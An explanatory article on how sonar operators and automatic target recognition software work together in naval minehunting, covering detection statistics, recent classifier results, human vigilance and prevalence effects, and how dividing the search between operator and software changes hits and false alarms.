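# Human-AI teaming in military mine clearance: combining expert and automated detectors, and how operators come to rely on them

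## How mines are found and who decides

Mine countermeasures is the military term for all work to find, avoid and remove mines. At sea, ships can keep to narrow routes that a navy has surveyed, or reduce the magnetic and acoustic signatures that set mines off. Minesweepers tow gear that physically disables mines or detonates them by imitating a passing ship. Minehunting is slower because a crew searches for mines one by one, usually with sonar, and deals with each where it lies.

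Sonar produces more imagery than people can comfortably read, so navies have added automatic target recognition (ATR), software that marks or classifies possible mines in sensor data. The operator, who examines that data, still decides whether to treat a contact as a mine. Researchers study how much operators and ATR gain by working together, and why operators sometimes follow the software too readily, ignore it or switch it off. Armies face the same questions on land with handheld detectors, ground radar and drone images, but the strongest evidence comes from mine clearance at sea.

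Naval mines are cheap, easy to lay and expensive to counter (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 2021). Some rest on the seabed, some float below the surface on a tether and some drift (Ceder, *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines*, 2026). A single mine can cripple a warship. In April 1988, the American frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck one in the Persian Gulf, and the explosion tore a hole in the ship (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *The Mine Gap*, 2026).

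Minehunting returned to the news in 2026, when Israel and the United States went to war with Iran at the end of February and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Ceder cited reports of Iranian mine-laying in March, while Slayton (2026), in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*, dated it to early April. US forces began preparing a clearance on 11 April, according to CENTCOM (2026), the American command for the Middle East. Bloomberg's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026) reported the International Maritime Organization's June estimate of about 80 mines. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, and divers or robotic craft destroyed the mines, according to Stephen N R in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*. On 28 August Admiral Brad Cooper, who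 heads CENTCOM, declared the internationally recognised routes free of Iranian mines, as quoted by Binnie in *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes*. Cooper gave no count of mines removed, Slayton noted, and a British shipping advisory centre was still charting a mined area that day. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have continued to claim mine strikes, including five on 1 December, according to Reuters' *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine in Strait* (2026). Naval experts doubt such claims, as Stickings and Watkins (2026) reported in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*. JMIC (2026), a maritime security information centre, listed four attacks on tankers in its bulletin of 12 November and attributed three to projectiles and none to a mine. It had earlier listed an explosion at a tanker's waterline without giving a cause.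 The number of mines the clearance missed is therefore unknown. Stephen N R describes the craft and the divers but not who, or what, examined the sonar images, the task on which ATR and operators work together.

### From survey to disposal

The stages of a minehunt are survey, detection, classification, identification and neutralisation. *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Canadian Forces hunted mines with underwater vehicles at the time, and the American teams in Hormuz followed much the same steps.

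In the survey, a crew programmes an autonomous underwater vehicle with a route, and the vehicle follows it, collecting sonar images. Navies also survey important shipping routes in advance and keep a database of the objects on the seabed. This is tedious and expensive, but it is useful later because an object that was already there ten years ago is much less worrying than one that appeared last week.

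Detection means picking a contact out of the images. Classification means deciding whether the contact is a mine-like object, which resembles a mine in the sensor data but has not yet been identified. ATR is used for both steps. Knocton and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the software scans the sonar images and highlights anything with mine-like characteristics, and the operator then examines what it highlighted. In some arrangements, the operator also searches the rest of the image.

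Identification means taking a closer look, by camera or diver, to establish whether the object is a mine and of what type. In the Canadian procedure, the crew dropped a marker near the target and sent a diver down with a handheld sonar. In bad visibility, divers sometimes had to work by touch, using their arm length as a measure. Ho and colleagues call the diver's verdict a classification, but navies usually use that word for the earlier judgement from the sonar image. For neutralisation, a diver places a charge, or a cheap "one-shot" vehicle steers up to the mine and explodes beside it. People make the decisions at both of these last steps, and ATR has influenced them only by helping to determine which objects were worth a visit.

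The operator usually reads the images after the vehicle has come back. Radio hardly travels under water and acoustic links carry little data, so a vehicle without a cable can send only a fraction of what its sonar records. In 2011 Ho and colleagues described live monitoring as rare, and even a vehicle's reports of its own position commonly arrived tens of seconds late. A vehicle on a cable, or a boat towing its sonar, can deliver images as it goes. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software can run aboard the vehicle or on a computer afterwards. The US Navy's Project AMMO aims to keep such software up to date.

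The operator's job depends heavily on whether the sonar images are recorded or live. Someone reading recorded images can stop, go back and compare two passes over the same patch of seabed, but may discover only then that the vehicle strayed off its route. An operator watching live has to keep pace with the sonar, but can order another look while the vehicle is still there.

### What a mine looks like to a sonar

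A sidescan sonar sends fans of sound to the left and right of a moving vehicle and records the strength of the echoes. Each pulse, or ping, adds one line to an image of the seabed as the vehicle moves forward. An object that stands up from the bottom reflects sound strongly from the side facing the sonar, which produces a bright patch called the highlight. The object also blocks sound from reaching the seabed behind it, so that strip returns no echo and appears as a dark area called an acoustic shadow. *Automated Detection of Mine-Like Objects in Side Scan Sonar Imagery* (Barngrover, 2014) illustrates this kind of shadow.

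The shadow is often the more informative of the two, because its outline follows the object's profile and its length depends on the object's height. On a flat seabed the geometry is simple. If the sonar travels at height H above the bottom, and an object of height h lies at horizontal distance R, similar triangles give a shadow of length

L = hR / (H − h).

When a sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, a mine half a metre high and 38 metres to the side casts a shadow 2 metres long. The same mine casts a longer shadow when it is farther away, so neither a person nor a program can learn to recognise a mine by a single fixed image.

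Synthetic aperture sonar combines the echoes of successive pings as though they had come from one much longer instrument. A sidescan sonar's beam widens with distance, so detail along the direction of travel blurs towards the edges of the image. Synthetic aperture sonar keeps that detail nearly constant across the image, but it requires heavy computing and very exact knowledge of how the vehicle moved. The operator still looks for a highlight and a shadow, but both are sharper.

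Rocks and debris produce highlights and shadows too. A boulder half a metre high casts as long a shadow as a mine of the same height, and an oil drum looks much like a cylindrical mine. Mines also lose their distinctive look when they sink into mud or gather marine growth. A smooth surface may return a strong sonar echo in one direction and almost nothing in another, as Ho and colleagues point out, and an object that absorbs sound may not show up at all. Knocton and colleagues write that mines remain hard to tell from other objects of their size, even with modern sensors of excellent resolution.

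ATR uses the same cues, so it makes the same kinds of mistakes. One of the measurements in Barngrover's software lays a small template over each part of the image, with separate regions for the highlight, the shadow and the surrounding seabed. A rock of the right proportions will fit this template fairly well. Barngrover aligned the example mines used for training by their highlights because their shadows varied in length. The vehicle's motion can also spoil the image for both people and software, and several of Barngrover's examples of difficult images were taken while the vehicle was turning.

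### Four outcomes and two numbers

When a person or a program judges whether a contact is a mine, there are four possible outcomes. A hit is a mine found, a miss is a mine overlooked, a false alarm is a harmless object called a mine, and a correct rejection is a harmless object passed over. The hit rate is the share of mines that the detector finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it calls mines.

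Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that calls everything a mine has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology and engineering that deals with such judgements, therefore splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the detector separates mines from everything else:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A detector that finds 84 per cent of the mines and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of the harmless objects has a d′ of about 2, while a detector that guesses has a d′ of 0.

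The criterion is the amount of evidence required to report a mine. A common measure is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values. A negative value means a liberal criterion, which produces more hits but also more false alarms, and a positive value means a strict one. Anyone can shift an ATR's criterion by changing a threshold, but raising its d′ requires better software or images.

Knocton and colleagues built their experiment around this distinction. They gave 70 people from a Canadian university community a simulated minehunting task with an ATR at two settings. Each setting covered 100 sonar images, half of which contained a mine. At the stricter setting, the ATR missed 11 of the 50 mines and raised 6 false alarms. At the liberal setting, it missed 5 and raised 12. The ATR classified 83 images correctly at each setting, and the researchers designed both settings to have a d′ of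 2. The values below are calculated from those counts, and the last column applies the same hit and false-alarm rates to a seabed where only one contact in a hundred is a mine.

| ATR setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion | Alarms that are mines, if half the contacts are mines | Alarms that are mines, if 1 contact in 100 is a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.78 | 0.12 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 87% | 6% |
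| Liberal | 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.99 | −0.29 | 79% | 4% |

The base rate is the share of contacts that are mines. The positive predictive value is the probability that a mine is present when the detector signals one. As the last two columns show, this value falls sharply when mines are rare, even though the software is the same. Among 1,000 contacts that include 10 mines, the liberal ATR marks 9 of the mines and about 238 harmless objects.

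The way participants respond to alarms in these experiments is therefore not a reliable guide to how operators will respond at sea. A participant who sees a mine in half the images learns that alarms are usually right, while an operator searching a real seabed with an equally good ATR would learn that they are usually wrong, because mines are much rarer there.

Knocton and colleagues explain that real ATR systems usually combine high sensitivity with a liberal criterion because designers fear a miss more than a false alarm. It is hard to say how liberal the criterion is, since navies do not release the settings of the systems they use. False-alarm rates are also hard to calculate for open searches, because a stretch of seabed has no obvious total of harmless objects to divide by. Engineers often count false alarms per image or per square kilometre instead, as Barngrover does, but those figures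 do not convert directly into d′.

### What a miss leaves behind

The steps of a minehunt multiply, and so do their failures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the survey covers 95 per cent of the mines. Detection and classification together catch 90 per cent of those, identification confirms 95 per cent of what is left, and neutralisation succeeds 98 times in 100. Then

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.80.

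Even if no single step goes badly, clearing a field of 20 mines leaves about 4 behind. If each mine is removed or missed independently of the others, the chance of removing all 20 is about 1 per cent.

The ATR and the operator together mainly affect the second number. Even if they were perfect and raised it to 1, the product would be only 0.88, and about 2 of the 20 mines would remain. However well they work together, they can't find mines in a strip of seabed that the vehicle never covered.

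A second search can miss the same mines as the first, because a mine half sunk in mud or lying among boulders is just as easy to overlook the second time. If the two searches' failures were independent, the second would leave fewer than one mine on average. Likewise, adding a second judge of the same image, human or machine, helps only if that judge catches mines that the first one misses.

False alarms are less serious than missed mines, but each one that gets past the operator sends a diver or a vehicle down to inspect a rock. In the example above, the liberal ATR marked 247 contacts to find 9 mines. Much of the operator's value comes from rejecting most of the 238 false alarms while keeping all 9 mines.

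### Trust and reliance

The ATR's accuracy is separate from how the operator uses it, and researchers also distinguish the operator's attitude from the operator's behavior. Trust is the attitude that the ATR will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Knocton and colleagues gave participants a trust questionnaire after each block of images with the ATR, along with another on confidence in their own ability to find mines.

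Trust in the software also differs from trust in the vehicle that carries the sonar. Ho and colleagues report that operators commonly have little trust that an autonomous vehicle will complete its mission, because they can't follow what it does under water. An operator who distrusts the vehicle might well still think highly of the ATR once the images are on the screen.

Reliance is what the operator does with the ATR's output, and it takes two forms. Compliance is acting on an alarm, for instance by sending a vehicle to inspect the contact. Reliance on silence is assuming there is no mine when the software raises no alarm, for instance by skipping unmarked images. Neither follows automatically from trust. An operator may inspect every alarm because standing orders require it, even while thinking the software is useless.

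Over-reliance means following the ATR more than its accuracy in the given conditions warrants, and under-reliance means following it less. The conditions matter as much as the software. With the liberal ATR and 10 mines in every 1,000 contacts, an operator who accepted every alarm as a mine would be wrong about 96 times in 100. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right just as often, but would discard 9 of the 10 mines. Unmarked contacts can mislead an operator even more, because the ATR is nearly always right to leave them unmarked. Only one of about 750 is a mine, so an operator could stop checking them for weeks without seeing a reason to resume.

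In the illustrative minefield, if poor use of the ATR cut the share of mines caught at detection and classification from 90 to 80 per cent, nearly 6 of the 20 mines would remain instead of 4.

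## What operators and automatic detectors each get right and wrong

Whether an operator relies on ATR too much or too little depends on how well each performs, and a fair comparison gives both the same sonar images. Kessel and Myers (2005) made an early comparison of this kind, using a library of 234 mine-like objects that researchers had placed on the seabed and 105 pieces of natural clutter. The task was to tell the man-made objects from the natural ones. They averaged the performance of ten people into a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the decision criterion moves from strict to liberal, and compared one algorithm with that curve.

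An ROC curve is a better measure than a single hit rate because it separates sensitivity from criterion. This curve still has limits. It averages ten people, so it doesn't show how well the best of them performed. About 70 per cent of the objects were targets, and the task was to tell mine-like objects from rocks, which is easier than telling a mine from an oil drum.

In 2014, Barngrover wrote that human operators still performed better than software. By 2021, the networks in Williams's *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* matched and even surpassed a human expert on synthetic aperture sonar images from a variety of environments. A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples which visual patterns mark a target. Williams's networks had between a thousand and a million times fewer adjustable parameters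 than earlier ones, and Williams called the work the first large-scale sonar study in which software compared favourably with people. The result covers only classification, which is one part of an operator's job. A classifier labels an object that another program has already cut out of the image, while an operator may have to find the object first.

The software also did better in Barngrover's own comparison, though under conditions that no minehunter works in. The test set was 450 sidescan images from San Diego Bay containing 150 views of 17 practice mines. Six volunteers viewed pieces of these images at five per second while a headset recorded the brain activity that accompanies noticing something. They did poorly, although one did far better than the other five. Barngrover blames the format, because a small mine could be anywhere in a piece shown for a fifth of a second. When volunteers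 saw only small cut-outs around the software's alarms, all of them did better, as R&D World reported, and some beat the software alone. An operator who can stop, zoom in and compare two passes might do better still, but the experiment did not test that.

### From image to alarm

Current ATRs usually start with a prescreener, a simple program that scans the whole image and cuts out the regions that reflect sound strongly. In *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data* (Williams, 2023), each cut-out is a square of 300 by 300 pixels. A neural network then scores each cut-out by estimating the probability that it contains a target. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

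The threshold sets the criterion, and Barngrover's results show how much it matters. That software was older and used no neural network. It slid a small window across the image and could require several neighbouring windows to look like a mine too before it raised an alarm. The counts below cover all 450 images.

| Neighbouring windows required | Mines found, of 150 | False alarms | Alarms that are mines |
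|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147 | 4,302 | 3% |
| 2 | 144 | 737 | 16% |
| 4 | 135 | 287 | 32% |

The setting in the last row misses 12 more mines than the one in the first row, but raises about 4,000 fewer false alarms. Barngrover also reports 146, 28 and 11 false alarms per square kilometre, but these figures are probably too low. Combined with the counts, they imply that each image covers a strip of seabed about a kilometre long. Since an image is only about 1,000 pixels long, each pixel would cover about a metre, and a mine would hardly show. The counts per image are more reliable, at nearly ten false alarms on the most liberal setting and fewer than one on the strictest.

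An automatic detector can miss a mine before it applies the threshold. If the prescreener misses a half-buried mine, the network never receives it, and a study that tests only the network does not count the miss. The detector's overall hit rate is the product of the two stages' hit rates, just as a minehunt's is the product of the hit rates of its steps.

### How good the software is now

Results from 2026 are good, but it is hard to tell from them how many mines a detector would find or how many hours it would waste. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of sidescan images. The other three papers used synthetic aperture sonar. *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Moore, Vetaw and Malof, 2026) tested how much altered copies of training images help. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) presented images of test shapes, such as cones, cylinders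 and spheres, collected over four years at sea. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) compared large networks with small ones.

| Study | Data | Test images | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, April | 1,170 images with 437 mine-like contacts | 86 cut-outs | Hit rate 91% |
| Moore and colleagues, July | 37,271 cut-outs, 1,660 of them targets | A random half of the same collection | Average precision 86.3 |
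| Zhang, August | More than 10,000 images | New images from the same surveys | Average precision 70.8 across object types, at one of two sonar frequencies |
| Moore and colleagues, September | 500,000 cut-outs from three locations | A location absent from the training data | Average precision 89.5 |

None of the four reports false alarms per square kilometre, but three report average precision. Researchers calculate average precision by lowering the threshold step by step, so that the hit rate rises towards 100 per cent, and averaging the precision (positive predictive value) along the way. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that guesses scores roughly the base rate.

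The September result is the most impressive because the researchers tested the network on a seabed it had not been trained on. But precision depends on how common targets are, and the researchers removed enough harmless objects to leave about 7 targets for every 30 of them. In that mixture, their best networks had a hit rate and a precision of about 90 per cent each, which implies false alarms on some 2.3 per cent of the harmless objects. The researchers' validation set, a separate collection for checking progress during training, had 159 harmless objects for each target. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, precision there would fall to about 20 per cent, and an operator would see about four false alarms for every target detected. The researchers also chose the best threshold after the test, using the correct answers, which would not be available at sea.

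The hit rate in *Mine-JEPA* has a different weakness, which is that it probably rests on few mine-like contacts. If the test cut-outs contained their proportionate share, there were about 44, and each one changed the hit rate by more than two percentage points. The network's lead over its main rival, which had learned from 1.7 billion ordinary pictures and found 88 per cent, would be little more than one contact.

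These numbers also make the claim that software can match experts harder to interpret. When Moore, Hurt and Malof trained a tiny network like Williams's on their own data, its average precision was only 55.4. This suggests that a network as good as an expert on one set of images may not be as good on another. The result doesn't refute Williams, because the data differed and no expert read the same cut-outs.

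### Where automatic target recognition fails

The most common problem for automatic detectors is a change of location. Every network that Moore, Hurt and Malof trained classified its training images almost perfectly, but scores at an unfamiliar location ranged from 55 to nearly 90. A network can classify its training images correctly by relying on incidental features, such as the texture of one bay's sand, that don't help elsewhere. Larger networks generally did better at the new location, as did networks pretrained on ImageNet, a huge collection of ordinary photographs. One large network without that pretraining scored 19.7, about what guessing would have achieved.

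Automatic detectors have long been criticized for poor results on unfamiliar data. *Model-based approach to the detection and classification of mines in sidescan sonar* therefore proposed an alternative design meant to work without training examples. Some seabeds are also harder than others even for software trained on them, so some ATR systems measure the difficulty of the seabed during a mission. *BenthicDINO* (2026) notes that sand ripples, for instance, produce highlights and shadows just as rocks do.

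*BenthicDINO* also reports that a network trained on unlabelled images of natural seabed, with no shipwrecks and almost nothing man-made in them, later outlined shipwrecks in Lake Huron better than networks trained on labelled images of those wrecks. Its training images also came from a different sonar than the Lake Huron images. Shipwrecks are much larger than mines, but the result shows that a network does not always fail when the scene changes.

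Automatic detectors may also need retraining to find new types of mine. Williams trained a network to find three geometric shapes, then tested it on rectangular blocks. It needed a little retraining to find them well. With only 50 examples of the new shape, adapting the old network worked better than training a new one, and the same was true after a change of sonar. Adapting a network to a new mine still requires sonar images of it, and a navy may have none at the start of a conflict.

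Detection accuracy varies widely even among familiar shapes. With Zhang's lower-frequency sonar, average precision was 90 for rings, whose hollow centre leaves a distinctive shadow, and 42 for spheres. Spheres cast blurred shadows, sink easily into rippled sand and resemble random bright spots on the seabed. Zhang separately labelled objects made of metal or similar materials that return a stronger echo. These were easier to detect than ordinary objects at the lower frequency but harder at the higher one, where the detector mistook 52 per cent of strong-echo cylinders for empty seabed. It had only 39 examples of these cylinders. It had two examples of a cube and scored zero on cubes.

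This kind of scarcity is normal. Blanford and Williams explain in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that training requires many separate views of each target, and that collecting more at sea can be prohibitively expensive. The cheapest remedy is to enlarge, shift or rotate existing images. In the July study, a combination of such changes raised one network's average precision from 74.8 to 86.3. The same combination lowered another network's score slightly, from 29.6 to 28.0, so a navy can't assume that a method that helps one ATR will help another.

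Synthetic images are the other remedy. A simulator can produce any mine at any angle, but it simplifies the way sound scatters and tends to leave out marine growth, stray echoes and changes in the speed of sound. Zhang warns that detectors trained only on simulated images often do badly on real ones. Synthetic images are more useful as a supplement. Kwon and colleagues added about 256,000 synthetic patches to 153,000 real ones in the first stage of training, where the network learns without labels, and it became better at telling mine-like contacts from other objects and bare seabed.

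### Where operators fail

Software doesn't get tired, while sonar operators regard fatigue as one of their main problems. Kobus and Lewandowski (1991), in *Critical Factors in Sonar Operation*, surveyed 538 operators from American submarines and surface ships, who averaged more than six years' experience. The operators rated 25 aspects of the job from 1 to 5, and the ability to stay alert came first at 4.58. In a random subsample of 200, 64 per cent named fatigue among their main stresses, and 57 people said that lack of sleep hurt their performance. Poor supervision drew more complaints than lack of sleep, and only 17 people mentioned boredom.

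The survey recorded the opinions of people who were not minehunters, so it can't show how many contacts a tired operator misses. The classic evidence on that is Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which grew out of wartime worries about radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. An operator watching live sonar faces a similar task, but one reading recorded images can take a break if the ship isn't waiting for the answer.

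Even alert people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

Later studies disagreed about why people miss more targets when targets are rare, and about whether this happens outside this kind of experiment. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, attributed much of the effect to people pressing "no" before they can stop themselves after a long run of "no" answers. When people were allowed to correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are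 Frequently Missed*, tried the same remedy with more difficult pictures that imitated baggage X-rays, and people still often missed some types of rare targets.

A radiology study had failed to find the prevalence effect before Wolfe's experiment appeared. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), Gur and colleagues varied the share of chest images with an abnormality between 2 and 28 per cent and found no significant change in the accuracy of 14 readers. However, they measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which stays the same if a reader only becomes stricter about what counts as abnormal. Wolfe and colleagues found this kind of shift in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), where rarity changed the criterion but not sensitivity. The two findings are therefore compatible, though Gur and colleagues also never made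 their abnormalities as rare as one in a hundred.

The study closest to an operator's situation is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer, and 50 without, into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, in which half the images showed a cancer, and missed 12 per cent.

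A stricter criterion is reasonable when targets are rare, but it becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with mines. These experiments did not involve mine hunting, so the percentages don't transfer directly to sonar. But a minehunter looks at many rocks for each mine, and there is no obvious reason why sonar operators would be immune to an effect found in radiologists. The 2007 experiments point to a possible remedy. Several attempts to shift people's criterion failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped them keep a better one afterwards.

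### Whether they miss the same mines

Suppose an operator and an automatic detector each miss 10 mines in 100. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss about one mine in 100. That number rises to ten if they miss the same mines. Most real pairs probably fall between these extremes. Measuring the overlap requires a mine-by-mine record of what each found in the same images, because it can't be worked out from their hit rates.

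The causes of the misses give some idea of how often operators and detectors miss the same mines. Fatigue doesn't change the image, so a mine that an operator misses at the end of a long watch may be easy for the software to find. Zhang's detector failed on cubes because it had only two examples, but a person who has never seen a cube on sonar could probably still work out what its shadow should look like. Misses of these kinds should overlap little. A sphere half sunk in rippled sand is hard for both to detect because the sonar has recorded very little that would reveal it.

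Operators can miss a mine because they never looked at it, or because they looked at it and failed to recognise it. Deza (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine Collaborative Search*, used eye tracking to separate these two kinds of miss. The images were not sonar, but the distinction applies to sonar too. An alarm can draw an operator's eye to a mine in a neglected corner of the image. If the operator has already looked at the contact and taken it for a rock, the operator has to reconsider that judgement for the alarm to help, and the software may well have scored the contact low because it resembles a rock.

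Barngrover's experiment offers some evidence that people and software don't raise exactly the same false alarms. When volunteers reviewed the software's alarms at its most liberal setting, many of them rejected a good number of the false ones while losing few mines. The experiment can't show whether people and software also miss different mines, because the volunteers saw only what the software had marked. At its strictest setting, the software had already discarded a tenth of the mines, so the volunteers had no chance to find them.

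Training can make the overlap worse. For the 2023 study, people labelled the cut-outs by eye, producing what Williams calls "operator truth". If a labeller mistakes a mine for a rock, the network learns to classify such mines as rocks. A test with labels from the same source would then count the network's miss as a correct rejection.

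## Dividing the search between operator and machine

Even when an operator and an ATR miss different mines, combining them can bring little benefit if the work is divided badly. Allen and Kessel argued in 2002 that aids wholly subordinate to the operator's judgement had disappointed because of how they divided responsibility. Such aids draw the software's alarms on the operator's sonar display and let the operator decide what to do about them. The arrangement is an obvious choice because nobody has to give up any authority and a navy can add the alarms to equipment it already owns.

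An operator who answers for every missed mine still has to search the whole image, and must also check the boxes drawn by the automatic target recognition (ATR) system. These boxes mostly add work if the ATR is worse than the operator. Even if the ATR is better, the operator can overrule it on contacts where it is right. Some experienced operators switch such aids off.

Allen and Kessel held that each detector's responsibility must match its ability. If software finds mines on flat sand more reliably than people do, it should have the main responsibility there, but software that raises hundreds of false alarms should not decide where divers go. Likewise, it makes little sense to hold an operator responsible for every image from a week's survey if nobody has time to read them all.

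They set out three strategies for using the software. In the familiar advisory strategy, the software's alarms serve as advice and the operator makes every decision. The advanced-sensor strategy treats the ATR as part of the sonar, so the operator receives contacts instead of raw images and the software is responsible for whatever it leaves out. The ergonomic strategy leaves detection to the operator and uses software to make looking easier, for instance by cleaning up an image or showing two views of the same contact side by side. This strategy has less potential benefit, but it produces no alarms for an operator to follow blindly or ignore.

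### One pair of detectors, two arrangements

A hypothetical example shows how much the results depend on how the operator and the ATR are combined. Suppose a survey produces 1,000 contacts, 10 of them mines. The ATR has a hit rate of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. The operator is stricter, with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that neither is more likely to misclassify a contact that the other got wrong.

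In a filter, the ATR examines everything and the operator reviews only what it marks. A mine has to get past both of them, so the rates multiply:

hit rate = 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882

false-alarm rate = 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

In a parallel search, both examine everything and either may raise an alarm. The pair misses a mine only if both miss it:

hit rate = 1 − (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.998

false-alarm rate = 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.28.

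| Arrangement | Contacts the operator examines | Mines reported, of 10 | False alarms | Reports that are mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1,000 | 9.0 | 99 | 8% |
| ATR alone | 0 | 9.8 | 198 | 5% |
| Filter | 208 | 8.8 | 20 | 31% |
| Parallel search | 1,000 | 9.98 | 277 | 3% |

The filter finds slightly fewer mines than the operator would alone, and can never find more than the weaker of its two stages, but it removes four-fifths of the false alarms and nearly four-fifths of the reading. The parallel search always finds at least as many mines as the better of the operator and the machine, but it saves the operator no time and produces nearly three times as many false alarms as the operator alone.

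The advisory strategy has no row because its result depends on what the operator does with the alarms. An operator who ignores them performs as if working alone. One who looks only at marked contacts uses the system as a filter, and one who adds every alarm to their own findings uses it as a parallel search. A navy that displays alarms and lets operators decide how to use them may not know which of these strategies they follow, and two operators on the same ship could follow different ones.

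Assuming that the two detectors err independently is optimistic, since a half-buried mine is hard for both to detect. In this example, though, overlap between their errors has little effect on hits. The filter's hit rate must be between 88 and 90 per cent, and the parallel search's between 98 and 100 per cent. Overlap can affect the filter's false alarms much more. If both detectors mistake the same rocks for mines, the operator could accept as many as 99 of them instead of 20, the same false alarms the operator would have raised alone. A navy considering a filter should therefore find out whether its operators reject the particular rocks that its ATR marks, which can't be determined from their false-alarm rate on ordinary seabed.

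The example also assumes that the operator is equally good in every arrangement, which probably understates the filter's benefit. Someone reading all 1,000 contacts sees one mine in a hundred, while someone reviewing the ATR's alarms sees about one in 21, and the visual search experiments showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. If the operator's hit rate fell to 70 per cent when reading everything but stayed at 90 per cent behind the filter, the operator alone would find 7 mines and the filtered pair still nearly 9. The parallel search would find almost as many mines as before, because the ATR would catch most of those the operator missed. Planting test targets among the images, like filtering, makes targets less rare and can keep operators alert.

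The better arrangement depends on what the navy wants to know. Suppose sending a vehicle to inspect a contact takes half an hour. The filter's reports would take about 14 hours to check, and the parallel search's about 144. A commander choosing between two routes can't spend six days on each and doesn't need to. If a route holds 10 mines, the filter is practically certain to report at least one, and that may be enough to choose the other route. The filter is less safe when there are few mines, since it would miss a single mine about 12 times in 100.

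If ships must use the channel, the commander needs to find all 10 mines. The filter would report all 10 only 28 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the parallel search. *Thales moves forward with development of uncrewed systems for MCM role* (Sánchez, 2026) quotes two retired members of the Italian Navy, Massimo Vianello and Giovanni Giorguli, who argue that a mine's military value lies partly in the uncertainty it creates. A clearance that probably leaves a mine behind removes little of that uncertainty, so six days of inspecting rocks may be worth it.

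### Filters in use

Filters are attractive at sea because a vehicle that can't send all its images may still be able to send a few small ones. Bedrock Ocean Exploration, a commercial survey company, announced in November 2026 that it was running ATR aboard its underwater vehicles. According to the company's statement, carried in Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), the software typically processes each completed survey line in less than a minute. When the vehicle surfaces, it sends each contact's position and sidescan image ashore, and the whole process usually takes less than five minutes. Experts then accept, reject or annotate the contacts. The company says the usual cycle of recovering and processing data takes days to months.

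The main advantage is that the vehicle is still there when the expert reads the image, so an expert who is unsure about a contact can ask for another pass from a different angle. This normally requires live monitoring. Bedrock's head of data, Bridgit Boulahanis, said that a list of coordinates from an algorithm "isn't a true contact" until an expert has confirmed it. The experts can also look at each detection with and without the software's interpretation, so they can form their own view of the image.

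None of this recovers a mine that the software failed to mark. Bedrock's vehicles also send snapshots from their sonars and magnetometer, and an expert may notice something there, but that is a much weaker check than a second search. The company uses the experts' decisions to retrain the software, so it can learn from the rocks they reject but not from mines that never reached them. Unless somebody also reads some of the discarded images, retraining will tend to reduce false alarms but not misses.

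Instead of applying a fixed threshold, a filter can rank the contacts by score and let the operator work down the list until time runs out. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) examined this approach for small landmines in drone images that record many wavelengths of light. Its main recommendation is to count how many candidates a person must review before reaching each mine, because the usual measure, the area under the ROC curve, can be high even when that count is large. Suppose one mine lies among 99,000 harmless spots and 200 of those score higher than the mine. The area under the curve is 99.8 per cent, but the operator has to reject 200 candidates before seeing the mine.

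An operator working down a ranked list also needs a rule for when to stop. The study suggests a fixed inspection budget, a calibrated score cutoff, or a "patience rule", which ends the search after a long enough run of candidates without a mine. Stopping after the first small batch is risky because some detectors rank their first mine below that batch and would look useless.

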